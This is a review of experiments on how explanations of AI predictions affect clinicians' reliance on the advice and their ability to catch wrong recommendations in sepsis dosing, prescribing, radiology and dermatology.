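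The content of the explanation may be the reason. The five patient measurements it listed were reasons for putting the patient in a particular group, not for the dose. The method also favoured measurements close to the group's average. For example, if a group averaged a pulse of 105 and a lactate of 2, a patient with a pulse of 104 and a lactate of 8 would see pulse ranked near the top of the list and lactate near the bottom, although the lactate is what would worry a doctor and might justify a different dose. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements did not make physiological sense.

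Trainees rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and senior doctors rated it at 2.0. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of using clinicians' own reports to judge an explanation. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite the same finding as a sign that the effects of explanations on clinical decisions are hard to predict.

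Doctors disagree so much about doses for sepsis that a modest effect would be hard to detect. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), a simulation with the same two treatments, physicians given identical information initially prescribed widely different doses. They changed their prescriptions in 46% of 228 trials after seeing an AI's suggestion. Nagendran and colleagues also found that doctors' doses varied more when the recommended dose was higher than what unaided doctors gave, and less when it was lower, whether the advice came from the AI or from other doctors' prescriptions.

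### Two experiments in which explanations added weight

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, reported a clear effect in the opposite direction from Laxar's result. They analysed answers from 28 health workers recruited online, including 20 nurses and 5 doctors. Each participant estimated the percentage chance that a patient would soon have a heart attack, then saw an AI's prediction and estimated again. Participants did this for two similar patients, once with a bare prediction and once with an explanation, in varying order.

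Both displays showed the patient's past diagnoses as dots. In the explained version, the diagnoses that influenced the prediction were blue, and yellow dots marked conditions the patient did not have but that would have changed the prediction. A short written summary appeared underneath. The explanation method is related to SHAP.

The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it (P = 0.002), so at least half of the participants ignored the bare prediction. With a weight of 0.31, someone who first estimated a 40% chance would move to about 59% if the model predicted 100%.

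Stated trust did not change (P = 0.881), and neither did participants' confidence in their own estimates. About 54% asked for an explanation after using the version without one, yet most were dissatisfied with the explanation they got. One doctor found that it crowded the screen and slowed the decision. Participants therefore relied more on the system without reporting more trust in it. This is the reverse of Laxar's result, in which physicians' stated trust rose but their reliance did not.

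*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports a second positive result. The 63 clinicians in it made each decision about blood products both before and after they saw the system's advice. Each judged six cases with each of the three displays, and the weight they gave the advice depended on both the display and their seniority:

| Clinicians | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and a clinical explanation |
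|---|---|---|---|
| Senior (faculty) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The differences between displays were statistically significant for the senior clinicians and residents but not for the fellows, who had already given the bare result the most weight. The paper's main conclusion is that the written explanation increased acceptance compared with both the result alone and SHAP alone.

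No clinician saw the written explanation without the chart. The text might have worked just as well alone, which would mean the clinicians were responding to medical reasoning rather than to an attribution. Or it may have helped them understand the chart. The difference matters to hospitals because software can produce a SHAP chart automatically for every patient, while a clinician has to write, or at least check, a sound clinical explanation.

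### Why the results differ

The same method of explanation can have a large or small effect depending on what the bare advice already tells the clinician. The four experiments offered quite different things:

| Experiment | Bare advice | What the explanation added | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laxar and colleagues | A survival probability | Factors with random values | None detected |
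| Nagendran and colleagues | Two exact doses | Reasons for the patient's group | None detected |
| Panigutti and colleagues | A prediction of a heart attack, with no probability | Relevant diagnoses and a short summary | Higher |
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | The system's result | A SHAP chart, with or without a clinical explanation | Higher, most of all with the clinical explanation |

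Panigutti's participants had to estimate the probability of a heart attack, but the AI told them only that the patient would have one, whether the chance was 55% or 95%. A participant who had estimated 40% would have little idea how far to raise that estimate, though a list of relevant diagnoses would give a rough sense of how strong the case was. By contrast, a physician in Vienna who read "62% survival" could average it with their own estimate of 50% without knowing the reasons behind it.

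Panigutti and colleagues counted the prediction of a heart attack as advice to answer 100%, so only a participant who declared a heart attack certain could reach a weight of advice of 1. A participant who moved from 40% to 70%, a sensible response to a system that is often but not always right, had a weight of only 0.5. Comparing their 0.31 with the 0.31 in Laxar's experiment is therefore misleading, but comparing their own two displays is still fair, because they used the same rule for both.

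The participants differed too. Most of Panigutti's were nurses, who may seldom estimate heart attack risk as a number, and those least familiar with the task gave the bare prediction the most weight. Laxar's physicians were specialists, and three-quarters had experience deciding which patients should get scarce treatment. But expertise can't fully explain the difference, because the senior clinicians in the blood study responded strongly to SHAP. Panigutti's result also needs to be replicated before we can rely on it much, because the study had only 28 participants, who each judged one patient per display.

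Explanations also differ in whether they give the reader new clinical information. Suppose a surgeon plans to order no blood for an operation, and a system recommends two units. A SHAP chart with a long bar for the patient's haemoglobin shows that haemoglobin strongly influenced the prediction. A note that patients with this haemoglobin level often need a transfusion after this operation gives the surgeon a medical reason to order blood, which would be just as good if it came from a textbook. A surgeon who reads the note may change the order without trusting the model any more than a surgeon who sees only the chart.

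The results by department fit this idea, though they don't prove it. The average weight of advice rose from 0.53 with the bare result to 0.79 with the clinical explanation in medical departments, and from 0.43 to 0.83 in emergency departments. In surgical departments it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a change that could be due to chance. Surgeons may already know how much blood their operations need, so a written explanation would give them less new information. To test this, researchers could give one group the note with the model's recommendation and another group the same note without any model.

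Explanations can also include information about the advice that a bare recommendation leaves out. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes a tool based on a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. While designing it, the researchers noticed that the model often rated several treatments as almost equally good, which doctors couldn't see from a single recommendation. So they designed a display that ranked five treatments by the model's rating and showed how often doctors had given each one to similar patients. A doctor who sees that the second choice is rated nearly as high as the first has a reason to give the recommendation less weight, which a chart of the patient's measurements would not provide.

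In the experiment with this tool, 24 intensive-care clinicians each judged one patient with no AI, then one with a bare recommendation, one with a SHAP chart and one with the ranked list, always in that order. The fixed order let them get used to the tool gradually, but practice could also explain anything they did differently with the SHAP chart. Panigutti and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the order.

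### Accepting more advice or deciding better

A short formula shows what happens when doctors follow a model more often. Among cases of disagreement over a yes-or-no decision, let *f* be the share in which the doctor follows the model and *q* the share in which the model is right. If the doctor follows good and bad advice equally often, then:

$$\text{share of correct decisions} = f q + (1 - f)(1 - q)$$

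Suppose an explanation leads doctors to follow the model in 70% of the cases where they disagree with it, instead of 50%. If the model is right in 80% of these cases, correct decisions rise from 50% to 62%, but if it is right in only 40%, they fall from 50% to 46%. Either way, the doctors follow the advice more often without judging it any better, so whether their decisions improve depends entirely on how often the model is right. Even with the better model, they make 14 errors per 100 disagreements by following it, up from 10.

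To show that an explanation helped doctors judge the advice, researchers need to measure how often doctors switch to correct advice and how often they keep their own correct judgment when the advice is wrong. They then need to compare both rates with those of doctors who see only the prediction.

The main experiments all lack at least one of these. Panigutti and colleagues chose only patients for whom the AI was correct, so any move toward its advice was an improvement. Nagendran and colleagues had no agreed correct dose to compare prescriptions with. The blood study's main result is about acceptance. Parikh and colleagues could measure accuracy, but they took both the correct answer and the algorithm's advice from the same index, and they did not test a version with explanations.

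Laxar and colleagues had real patients. With enough of them, researchers can in principle score probabilities against what happened by using the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the estimated probability of survival, and *o* is 1 if the patient survived and 0 if not, so a lower score is better. A physician who lowers an estimate from 60% to 40% for a patient who dies reduces that patient's contribution from 0.36 to 0.16. Lower average scores with explained predictions than with bare ones would be evidence of better judgement. But the Vienna physicians estimated each patient's chance of survival if admitted to intensive care, and nobody can know whether a patient who was never admitted would have survived there. A study of this kind would need physicians to predict a recorded outcome, such as whether the patient died within 30 days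 under the care they actually received.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises the clinical literature as showing that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to advice, but don't necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect. The first claim is too strong, because Laxar and Nagendran found no change in reliance. The second has some support from Naiseh and colleagues' experiment on chemotherapy prescriptions (2023). According to Rosenbacke, the 41 doctors and pharmacists who took part were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them notice when a recommendation was incorrect.

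Diagnosis offers clearer right answers than prognosis or dosing. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung disease in 40 written cases with advice from a conversational AI. The AI's explanation appeared as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format affected how much the doctors said they trusted the AI, with highlighted text rated highest, but did not significantly affect their accuracy. They got 97.5% of the diagnoses right when the AI was more reliable and 95.5% when it was less reliable, so no format could have improved their accuracy much. The study did not include a bare prediction for comparison.

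DHInsights, a trade publication, reports an experiment on image diagnosis in which physicians saw predictions both with and without explanations written by a language model. The explanations did not make the physicians significantly more accurate, but their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. This could help patients even if it doesn't change the first decision, because a doctor who knows which judgements are less likely to be right can order another test or ask a colleague.

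## Do explanations help clinicians catch a wrong prediction?

In most experiments so far, explanations have not clearly helped clinicians catch wrong predictions. Wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate, and in the two largest tests, explanations restored little or none of the lost accuracy. But some of the explanations could hardly have revealed the mistake, and a small 2026 experiment suggests that clinicians check more when a display shows them where to look.

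### How a bad reason should give the model away

The main safety argument for explanations is that a doctor who sees why a model made a prediction can tell when the reason is bad. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) describe how this would work in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. A doctor shown unsafe advice and an explanation of it would notice a fault in the explanation, or find nothing in it to justify such unusual advice, and then reject the advice.

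The argument fails at once if the explanation contains no bad reason to notice. Whether it does depends on what caused the mistake. Suppose a hospital shows a SHAP chart beside each risk from the invented infection model, to which it has added asthma as an input:

| Cause of the wrong prediction | What the chart shows |
|---|---|
| Someone entered another patient's lactate result | A long bar for high lactate |
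| The model has learned that asthma protects patients | A bar for asthma that lowers the risk |
| The patient has kidney failure, which the model ignores | Sensible bars for the usual findings |

A doctor can catch the lactate mistake by looking up one blood test, and the asthma mistake by knowing how hospitals treat asthma. Nothing in the chart for the patient with kidney failure shows that the prediction is wrong, and because the bars look sensible, the chart may even make it more convincing. CORONET made this kind of mistake when it recommended sending home two patients with complications of chemotherapy.

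A doctor may miss a bad reason shown in an explanation by not looking at it or by misreading it, as most medical students did with the percentages in QCancer explanations. Reading an explanation can also distract from the case, which may be why lay people who saw an apartment-price model's coefficients were worse at correcting its big mistakes. A doctor who notices a strange reason may still keep the prediction, since it could be right anyway. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or bad. The participants may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice was sound.

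Explanations can help doctors catch some wrong predictions and make them more likely to miss others, and these effects can cancel out. Suppose doctors reject half of a model's wrong predictions when they see no explanation. Of 100 wrong predictions, explanations show a visibly bad reason for 30 and a plausible one for 70. If explanations raise the rejection rate to 80% for the 30 and lower it to 40% for the 70, doctors reject 24 + 28 = 52 wrong predictions instead of 50. An experiment using these predictions would find almost no average effect. The result depends heavily on which mistakes the researchers include.

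### Choosing an antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested several explanation formats on 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants. Nearly nine in ten were psychiatrists, and half had been prescribing for ten years or more. Each chose a drug in 17 written cases, which the researchers created by changing the names and ages of five invented patients.

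In five of the cases, the clinicians received no advice. In the other 12, they saw a list of five drugs with one highlighted at the top. The list showed the predicted chance that the patient would keep taking each drug for at least three months and the predicted risk that the patient would stop. The display resembled a risk model's output, but the researchers had invented the figures. They made the top recommendation correct in eight cases and incorrect in four. One incorrect list put venlafaxine first, a poor choice for that patient, who had heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

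The recommendation came in one of four forms:

- No explanation.
- A placebo, which stated only that recommendations were based on patients' diagnosis codes.
- Features, meaning four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction.
- Prescribing rules that two experts had written, such as favouring sedating drugs for people who can't sleep. Some of the rules gave reasons to avoid a drug.

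The placebo was meant to separate the effect of having any explanation from the effect of its content. Five experts with an average of 26 years in practice rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice. A clinician's score was the experts' most common rating of the drug the clinician chose. With no advice, the clinicians averaged 0.357.

| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with incorrect advice |
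|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All forms together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Incorrect advice lowered the average score from 0.357 to 0.299 (P = 0.0018), while correct advice did not raise it significantly. Incorrect advice with a list of features produced the lowest score, 0.262, which was significantly below the score without advice (P = 0.004).

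That last result is a comparison with clinicians who saw no advice. Clinicians who saw incorrect advice without an explanation scored 0.298, and the gap between that and the 0.262 scored with an explanation is small enough to be chance. The experiment is good evidence that listing features did not protect clinicians from bad advice, but much weaker evidence that the list itself did harm.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the features did worst because they gave less information than the rules, and people tend to find simple explanations more believable. Another possible reason, suggested by the venlafaxine case, is that a prescriber who sees heart disease on the list of features may assume that the model has allowed for it. A rule against giving the drug to such patients would give the prescriber a reason to refuse. When the advice was incorrect, scores were highest with the rules, but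 that difference could also be due to chance.

The clinicians did not seem to notice when they were doing worse. On a five-point scale, their average confidence was 3.67 with no advice, 3.65 with correct advice and 3.62 with incorrect advice. They rated incorrect recommendations as slightly less helpful than correct ones (3.40 vs. 3.52), so they may have sensed that something was wrong. The type of explanation affected neither their confidence nor their helpfulness ratings.

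Under-reliance lowered these clinicians' scores far more than over-reliance did. A clinician who always took the top recommendation would have scored 0.667 over the 12 cases with advice. The clinicians averaged 0.356, almost the same as they scored with no help. When the advice was correct, they would have scored 1 by following it, but they averaged 0.384. No explanation format fixed this either. Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who said they were not familiar with it at all.

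The clinicians had some excuse for ignoring good advice. Several drugs are often reasonable for the same patient, and the score measures agreement with five experts from one region of the United States. The researchers had also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn from experience whether to trust a particular model.

### A model that looked at bones

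In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately built models that relied on bad reasons, then displayed those reasons. The experiment tested image diagnosis, although the clinicians also had written information about each patient. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, from 13 American states, read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't supply the blood with enough oxygen or clear it of carbon dioxide. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

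Researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with every AI prediction and 231 to see the predictions alone. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. The clinicians judged two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73%. They saw predictions from a standard model that read the chest X-ray in three other cases, and from a model with a systematic bias in three more. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

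The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how heat maps could show that a model was relying on an irrelevant feature, such as low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of a lung infection. A clinician who understood the heat map therefore had grounds to overrule the model.

| Change from the 73% baseline, in percentage points | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
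|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment rules out a full recovery, but the heat maps may have slightly increased the loss or usefully reduced it, by up to nearly two-thirds.

The harm from a biased prediction was also much larger than the benefit from a good one. If a ward received a mix of the predictions in the left-hand column, clinicians would do worse with the AI than without it once more than about one in five predictions was biased. With heat maps, the threshold would be about one in three, though the differences behind this improvement could be due to chance.

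The result also matters for policy, because regulatory guidance had called for explanations to limit the harm from models' errors. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, presents the experiment as a test of that idea.

### Were heat maps a fair test?

Heat maps may be a weak kind of explanation, in which case their failure is little evidence against better ones. Radiology research supports the view that they are weak. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports a 2022 study by Saporta, Lungren, Rajpurkar and others, who tested seven common heat-map methods on ten conditions that doctors diagnose from X-rays. The heat maps were consistently worse than human experts at marking where the disease was.

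Heat maps seem to add little even to good predictions. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

Jabbour accepts part of the objection. She told Michigan Medicine, the university's medical centre, that researchers still have much to do before clinicians can use explanation tools to understand why a model reached a decision.

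But the objection does not explain everything that went wrong. In this experiment, the heat maps correctly showed that the model was using the bones, but clinicians had to work out from a coloured rib that it was estimating the patient's age. A SHAP chart for an ordinary risk model would print the word "age", but a long bar for "age 84" would not look absurd beside a prediction of pneumonia, because old people do get pneumonia more often. The doctor would have to judge that the bar was too long, which is much harder than noticing that it should not be there.

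The explanations in the antidepressant experiment used words without images, and they did not help clinicians resist bad advice either. So the weakness of heat maps is a good reason not to apply Jabbour's numbers directly to risk models, but it is not evidence that another format would have worked.

### Where doctors look when the advice is dangerous

Doctors have to look at an explanation to recognise a bad reason in it. Nagendran and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to record where doctors looked in a simulated intensive-care room in London, with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Of the 38 doctors who took part, 19 produced usable eye-tracking data.

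Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then showed doses from an invented AI, and the doctor could revise the prescription. The AI's doses were safe for four patients and unsafe for two. In one unsafe case, the AI recommended a much higher vasopressor dose for a patient with leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

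Four explanations appeared with every recommendation, one in each corner of the screen. They showed how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, how it would change the short-term risk of death, which five inputs mattered most, and which three past patients had most influenced the system.

The researchers counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Doctors made an average of 704 fixations on the AI's screen when the advice was safe and 962 when it was unsafe (P = 0.002). They looked mainly at the recommendation itself. Fixations on an explanation rose from an average of 75 with safe advice to 94 with unsafe advice, but this difference could be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues calculate that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference of this size, so the study found no clear shift in attention to the explanations but did not establish that doctors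 ignored them.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 doctors were asked whether they would step in if a machine were about to give an AI's recommended doses automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. The doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice. The most likely explanation is that they compared the AI's dose with the one they had just chosen and saw at once that it was far off.

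The explanations had little chance to help in this study. All four were identical whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so they contained no clue to the danger. Every doctor saw them, so there was no comparison group without explanations. The researchers also made the unsafe doses extreme. Doctors would find a dose that is only somewhat too high harder to notice, so a good explanation would help them more.

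Doctors can also be influenced by advice they reject. They changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg a minute after seeing unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, partly because the unsafe doses were much further from their own. They changed their fluid doses less after unsafe advice (40 ml an hour, compared with 80 after safe advice). Measured by weight of advice, unsafe recommendations influenced doctors about as much as safe ones.

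The last step of the safety argument relies on the doctor to overrule the model. Once for each of the 38 doctors, after the doctor had correctly rejected the model's advice, a nurse following a script argued for the model. Two junior doctors gave way, and the other 36 doctors did not change their minds.

After the session, the 19 doctors with eye-tracking data rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings of each type of explanation were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

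### Doctors trained to expect mistakes

If explanations don't make clinicians suspicious enough to catch wrong predictions, training might. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial of 44 physicians that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had already completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. The trial concerns diagnoses from a language model, so it bears on risk models only indirectly.

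The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of them were offered the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians scored the participating physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

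These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss in the affected cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. GPT-4o is an old model, but that matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A more serious limit is that all the physicians had taken the course. They still followed bad advice, but the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without the training.

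The trial also did not compare recommendations with and without reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns that a language model's fluent, assured text may make an answer seem more reliable than it is. None of the studies in the review tested this directly.

Clinicians may also check a system's predictions less carefully after it has been right several times. The same review describes an experiment, again on image diagnosis, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

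This loss is far larger than the one in the antidepressant experiment, where participants were told that each recommendation came from a new model and so could not come to trust any model from its past results. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a risk model on a ward is more like the mammogram system, because staff see it get many patients right before it gets one wrong.

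### Making the check cheaper

Why would a trained doctor accept advice without checking it? One answer is that checking takes effort and usually finds nothing. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, adopt an account that Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which people weigh the cost of checking against its benefit. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking cheap enough to be worth doing. In its simplest form, a check is worthwhile when:

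$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here *p* is the probability that the advice is wrong, *d* is the probability that the check would reveal the mistake, *L* is the loss from an uncaught mistake and *c* is the time the check takes. Suppose a model is wrong in 1 case in 10, a check reveals half of its mistakes, and a doctor would spend an hour to prevent an uncaught mistake. The check is then worth 3 minutes of the doctor's time (0.1 × 0.5 × 60), so the doctor will do it if it takes one minute but not if it takes five.

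Doctors don't do this calculation on the ward, but the formula still leads to useful predictions. If the model improves until it is wrong in only 1 case in 50, the same check is worth only 36 seconds of a doctor's time, so doctors have less reason to check a better model. An explanation can help by making the check quicker or more likely to catch a wrong prediction. A chart that doctors have to read on top of the patient's record does neither, unless it points to something they can verify quickly.

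In experiments with lay people solving mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance on an AI when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify. Researchers can also require people to think before they accept advice, without making the advice easier to verify. Bjelogrlic and colleagues note that such designs reduce over-reliance but make a system less pleasant to use.

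The closest test on people with clinical training is *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which again concerns images. Its 56 participants were medical students on clinical placements, residents and senior doctors. Each participant looked at 24 chest X-rays and judged whether each one showed fluid around the lungs. The advice they received was right for 18 of the X-rays and wrong for 6.

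Half of the participants could open an "evidence card" with instructions for checking the AI's advice. It listed the region of the X-ray to inspect and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. Unlike a heat map, which describes the model, the card did not explain why the AI had reached its answer.

| When the AI was wrong | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
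| Eye movements between the advice and the X-ray, per case | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Time looking at the X-ray | 4.3 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Accepted the advice without any recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The card increased both measures of looking, and the increase was larger when the AI was wrong than when it was right, as the cost-of-checking account predicts.

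The effect on decisions was much smaller. Each group received wrong advice 168 times, and the group with the card rejected it about nine more times. Han and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of better diagnosis. Even with the card, participants accepted more than four in ten of the wrong answers, in a task with only two possible answers. More eye movement can also be a sign of confusion.

The earlier experiments loosely fit this account. In Jacobs's experiment, clinicians could check the prescribing rules against the patient in front of them, and those given bad advice scored highest when they saw the rules, although the difference was not reliable. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians saw heat maps and had to work out for themselves what a highlighted bone meant. In the simulated intensive-care room, checking took almost no effort because the doctors had just chosen their own dose,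 and they caught most of the dangerous advice, apparently without using the explanations much.

The inputs are the part of a risk prediction that a doctor can check. If a display showed each measurement with its time, source and contribution to the risk, a doctor could spot a lactate result from another patient in seconds. A short list of what the model leaves out might make the error for the patient with kidney failure as easy to spot. None of these experiments tested either idea on a risk model.

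## Why does the same explanation help some clinicians and mislead others?

Clinicians seem to judge an explanation by comparing it with their own reasoning. Because they reason differently, the same explanation can reassure one clinician and put off another, and a study that reports only an average can miss both reactions. The comparison is also an unreliable test of whether a prediction is correct, since a model may give familiar reasons for a wrong prediction or reach a correct one for reasons the clinician has never considered. Most of the evidence comes from studies that used images and small groups, although two studies used risk models.

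### Ten people, one explanation

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the age on a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which they aren't trained to do. Although the task uses images, the answer is a number, as it is with a risk model.

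The participants judged fetal age from 65 images in each of three rounds, at least a day apart. In the first round, they saw only the image. In the second, they also saw the model's estimate, a range of about two weeks. The third added an explanation, which matched parts of the image with similar parts of training images of fetuses whose age was known.

The average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 with the model's estimate and 14.3 when the explanation was added. The first improvement was statistically significant (P = 0.008), but the second could easily be due to chance (P = 0.6). The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it.

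Behind the small average change, six people became more accurate with the explanation and four became less accurate. Five of them show how much the reactions differed:

| Change in average error | Estimates within the model's range, before and after the explanation | What the participant said about the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| −7.1 days | 49% → 98% | Seeing where the model looked improved trust and understanding |
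| −7.1 days | 29% → 37% | It showed where to look but was sometimes completely off |
| −1.1 days | 100% → 100% | It helped |
| +0.4 days | 100% → 100% | Not very useful, since proof of accuracy would be enough |
| +4.4 days | 97% → 69% | It removed any interest in what the algorithm thought |

The people in the first and last rows saw the same kind of explanation from the same model. One went from agreeing with the model half the time to almost always, while the other had almost always agreed and then began to ignore it. The model was usually more accurate than they were, so the change helped the person who came to agree with it more and hurt the other.

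Nobody did a third round without the explanation, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. But participants who rated the explanation as more helpful tended to improve more (a correlation of −0.74 between their rating and the change in their error). In the sepsis experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, by contrast, doctors' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it influenced them. Nothing recorded beforehand about the ten participants, including age, clinical experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit, though with so few people only a very strong link would have shown up.

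### Was it right to move toward the model?

Nicolson and colleagues also examined whether participants relied on the model at the right times. The usual measures of calibrated reliance apply only when each model output is either right or wrong, but an estimate in days can be off by any amount. Any cut-off, such as "wrong if more than a week out", would be arbitrary. So they compared the model's error with the participant's error in the first round. If the model was closer to the truth, the participant should move toward its estimate, and otherwise should not.

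Suppose a fetus is really 20 weeks old and a sonographer's first estimate is 24 weeks:

| Model's estimate | Sonographer moves toward it | Sonographer does not |
|---|---|---|
| 21 weeks (better than the sonographer's) | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| 15 weeks (worse than the sonographer's) | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The measure depends on whether the sonographer moves toward the model's estimate, regardless of how accurate the new estimate is. If the true age is 20 weeks, the model's estimate is 15 and the sonographer moves from 24 to 20, the new estimate is exactly right but still counts as over-reliance. A shift of one day also counts as much as copying the model's estimate.

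By this measure, participants relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of the images without the explanation and 69.2% with it. Their weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71. Both differences could be due to chance. In the round with explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, so the typical mistake was still to ignore the model when it was more accurate than they were.

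Participants reported slightly less trust in the algorithm, but the changes were not statistically significant. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1. Participants' confidence in their own estimates rose from 3.33 to 3.39 (P = 0.014), but people may grow more confident by a third attempt regardless of what they see. Their comfort with using such models in their own practice fell from 4.3 at the start to 3.5 at the end.

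The measure would suit a model that predicts survival in months but not one that gives only a probability, because researchers can eventually compare a forecast in months with how long the patient lived.

### Physicians and lay people looking at skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians and found that reactions differed with training. This is the image diagnosis experiment that DHInsights reported when *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. Participants saw photographs of skin without the patient's history, so the study provides no direct evidence about risk prediction.

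Participants in all four groups saw the AI's prediction and its confidence level. One group saw only these, and the other three also saw one each of the following explanations: a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

The lay people had to say whether a mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Without help, they were right 69.7% of the time. The AI was right about 10 of the 12 images that each of them saw, and it changed their accuracy as follows, in percentage points:

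| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation made both the gain and the loss about one and a half times as large as with the bare prediction. That is what would happen if it led people to follow the AI more often without helping them tell when it was right. The gain outweighed the loss overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

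The physicians had a harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each image. Without help, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised that by 21.5 points on average. The bare prediction added the most (25.8 points) and the written explanation the least (17.7), but this difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any display.

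Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice. The physicians' accuracy is weak evidence for that because it couldn't have fallen much. If they did about as well on the images that the AI got wrong as on the rest, copying every wrong prediction would have lowered their accuracy by only about 11 points. The lay people, whose accuracy started near 70%, could have lost much more.

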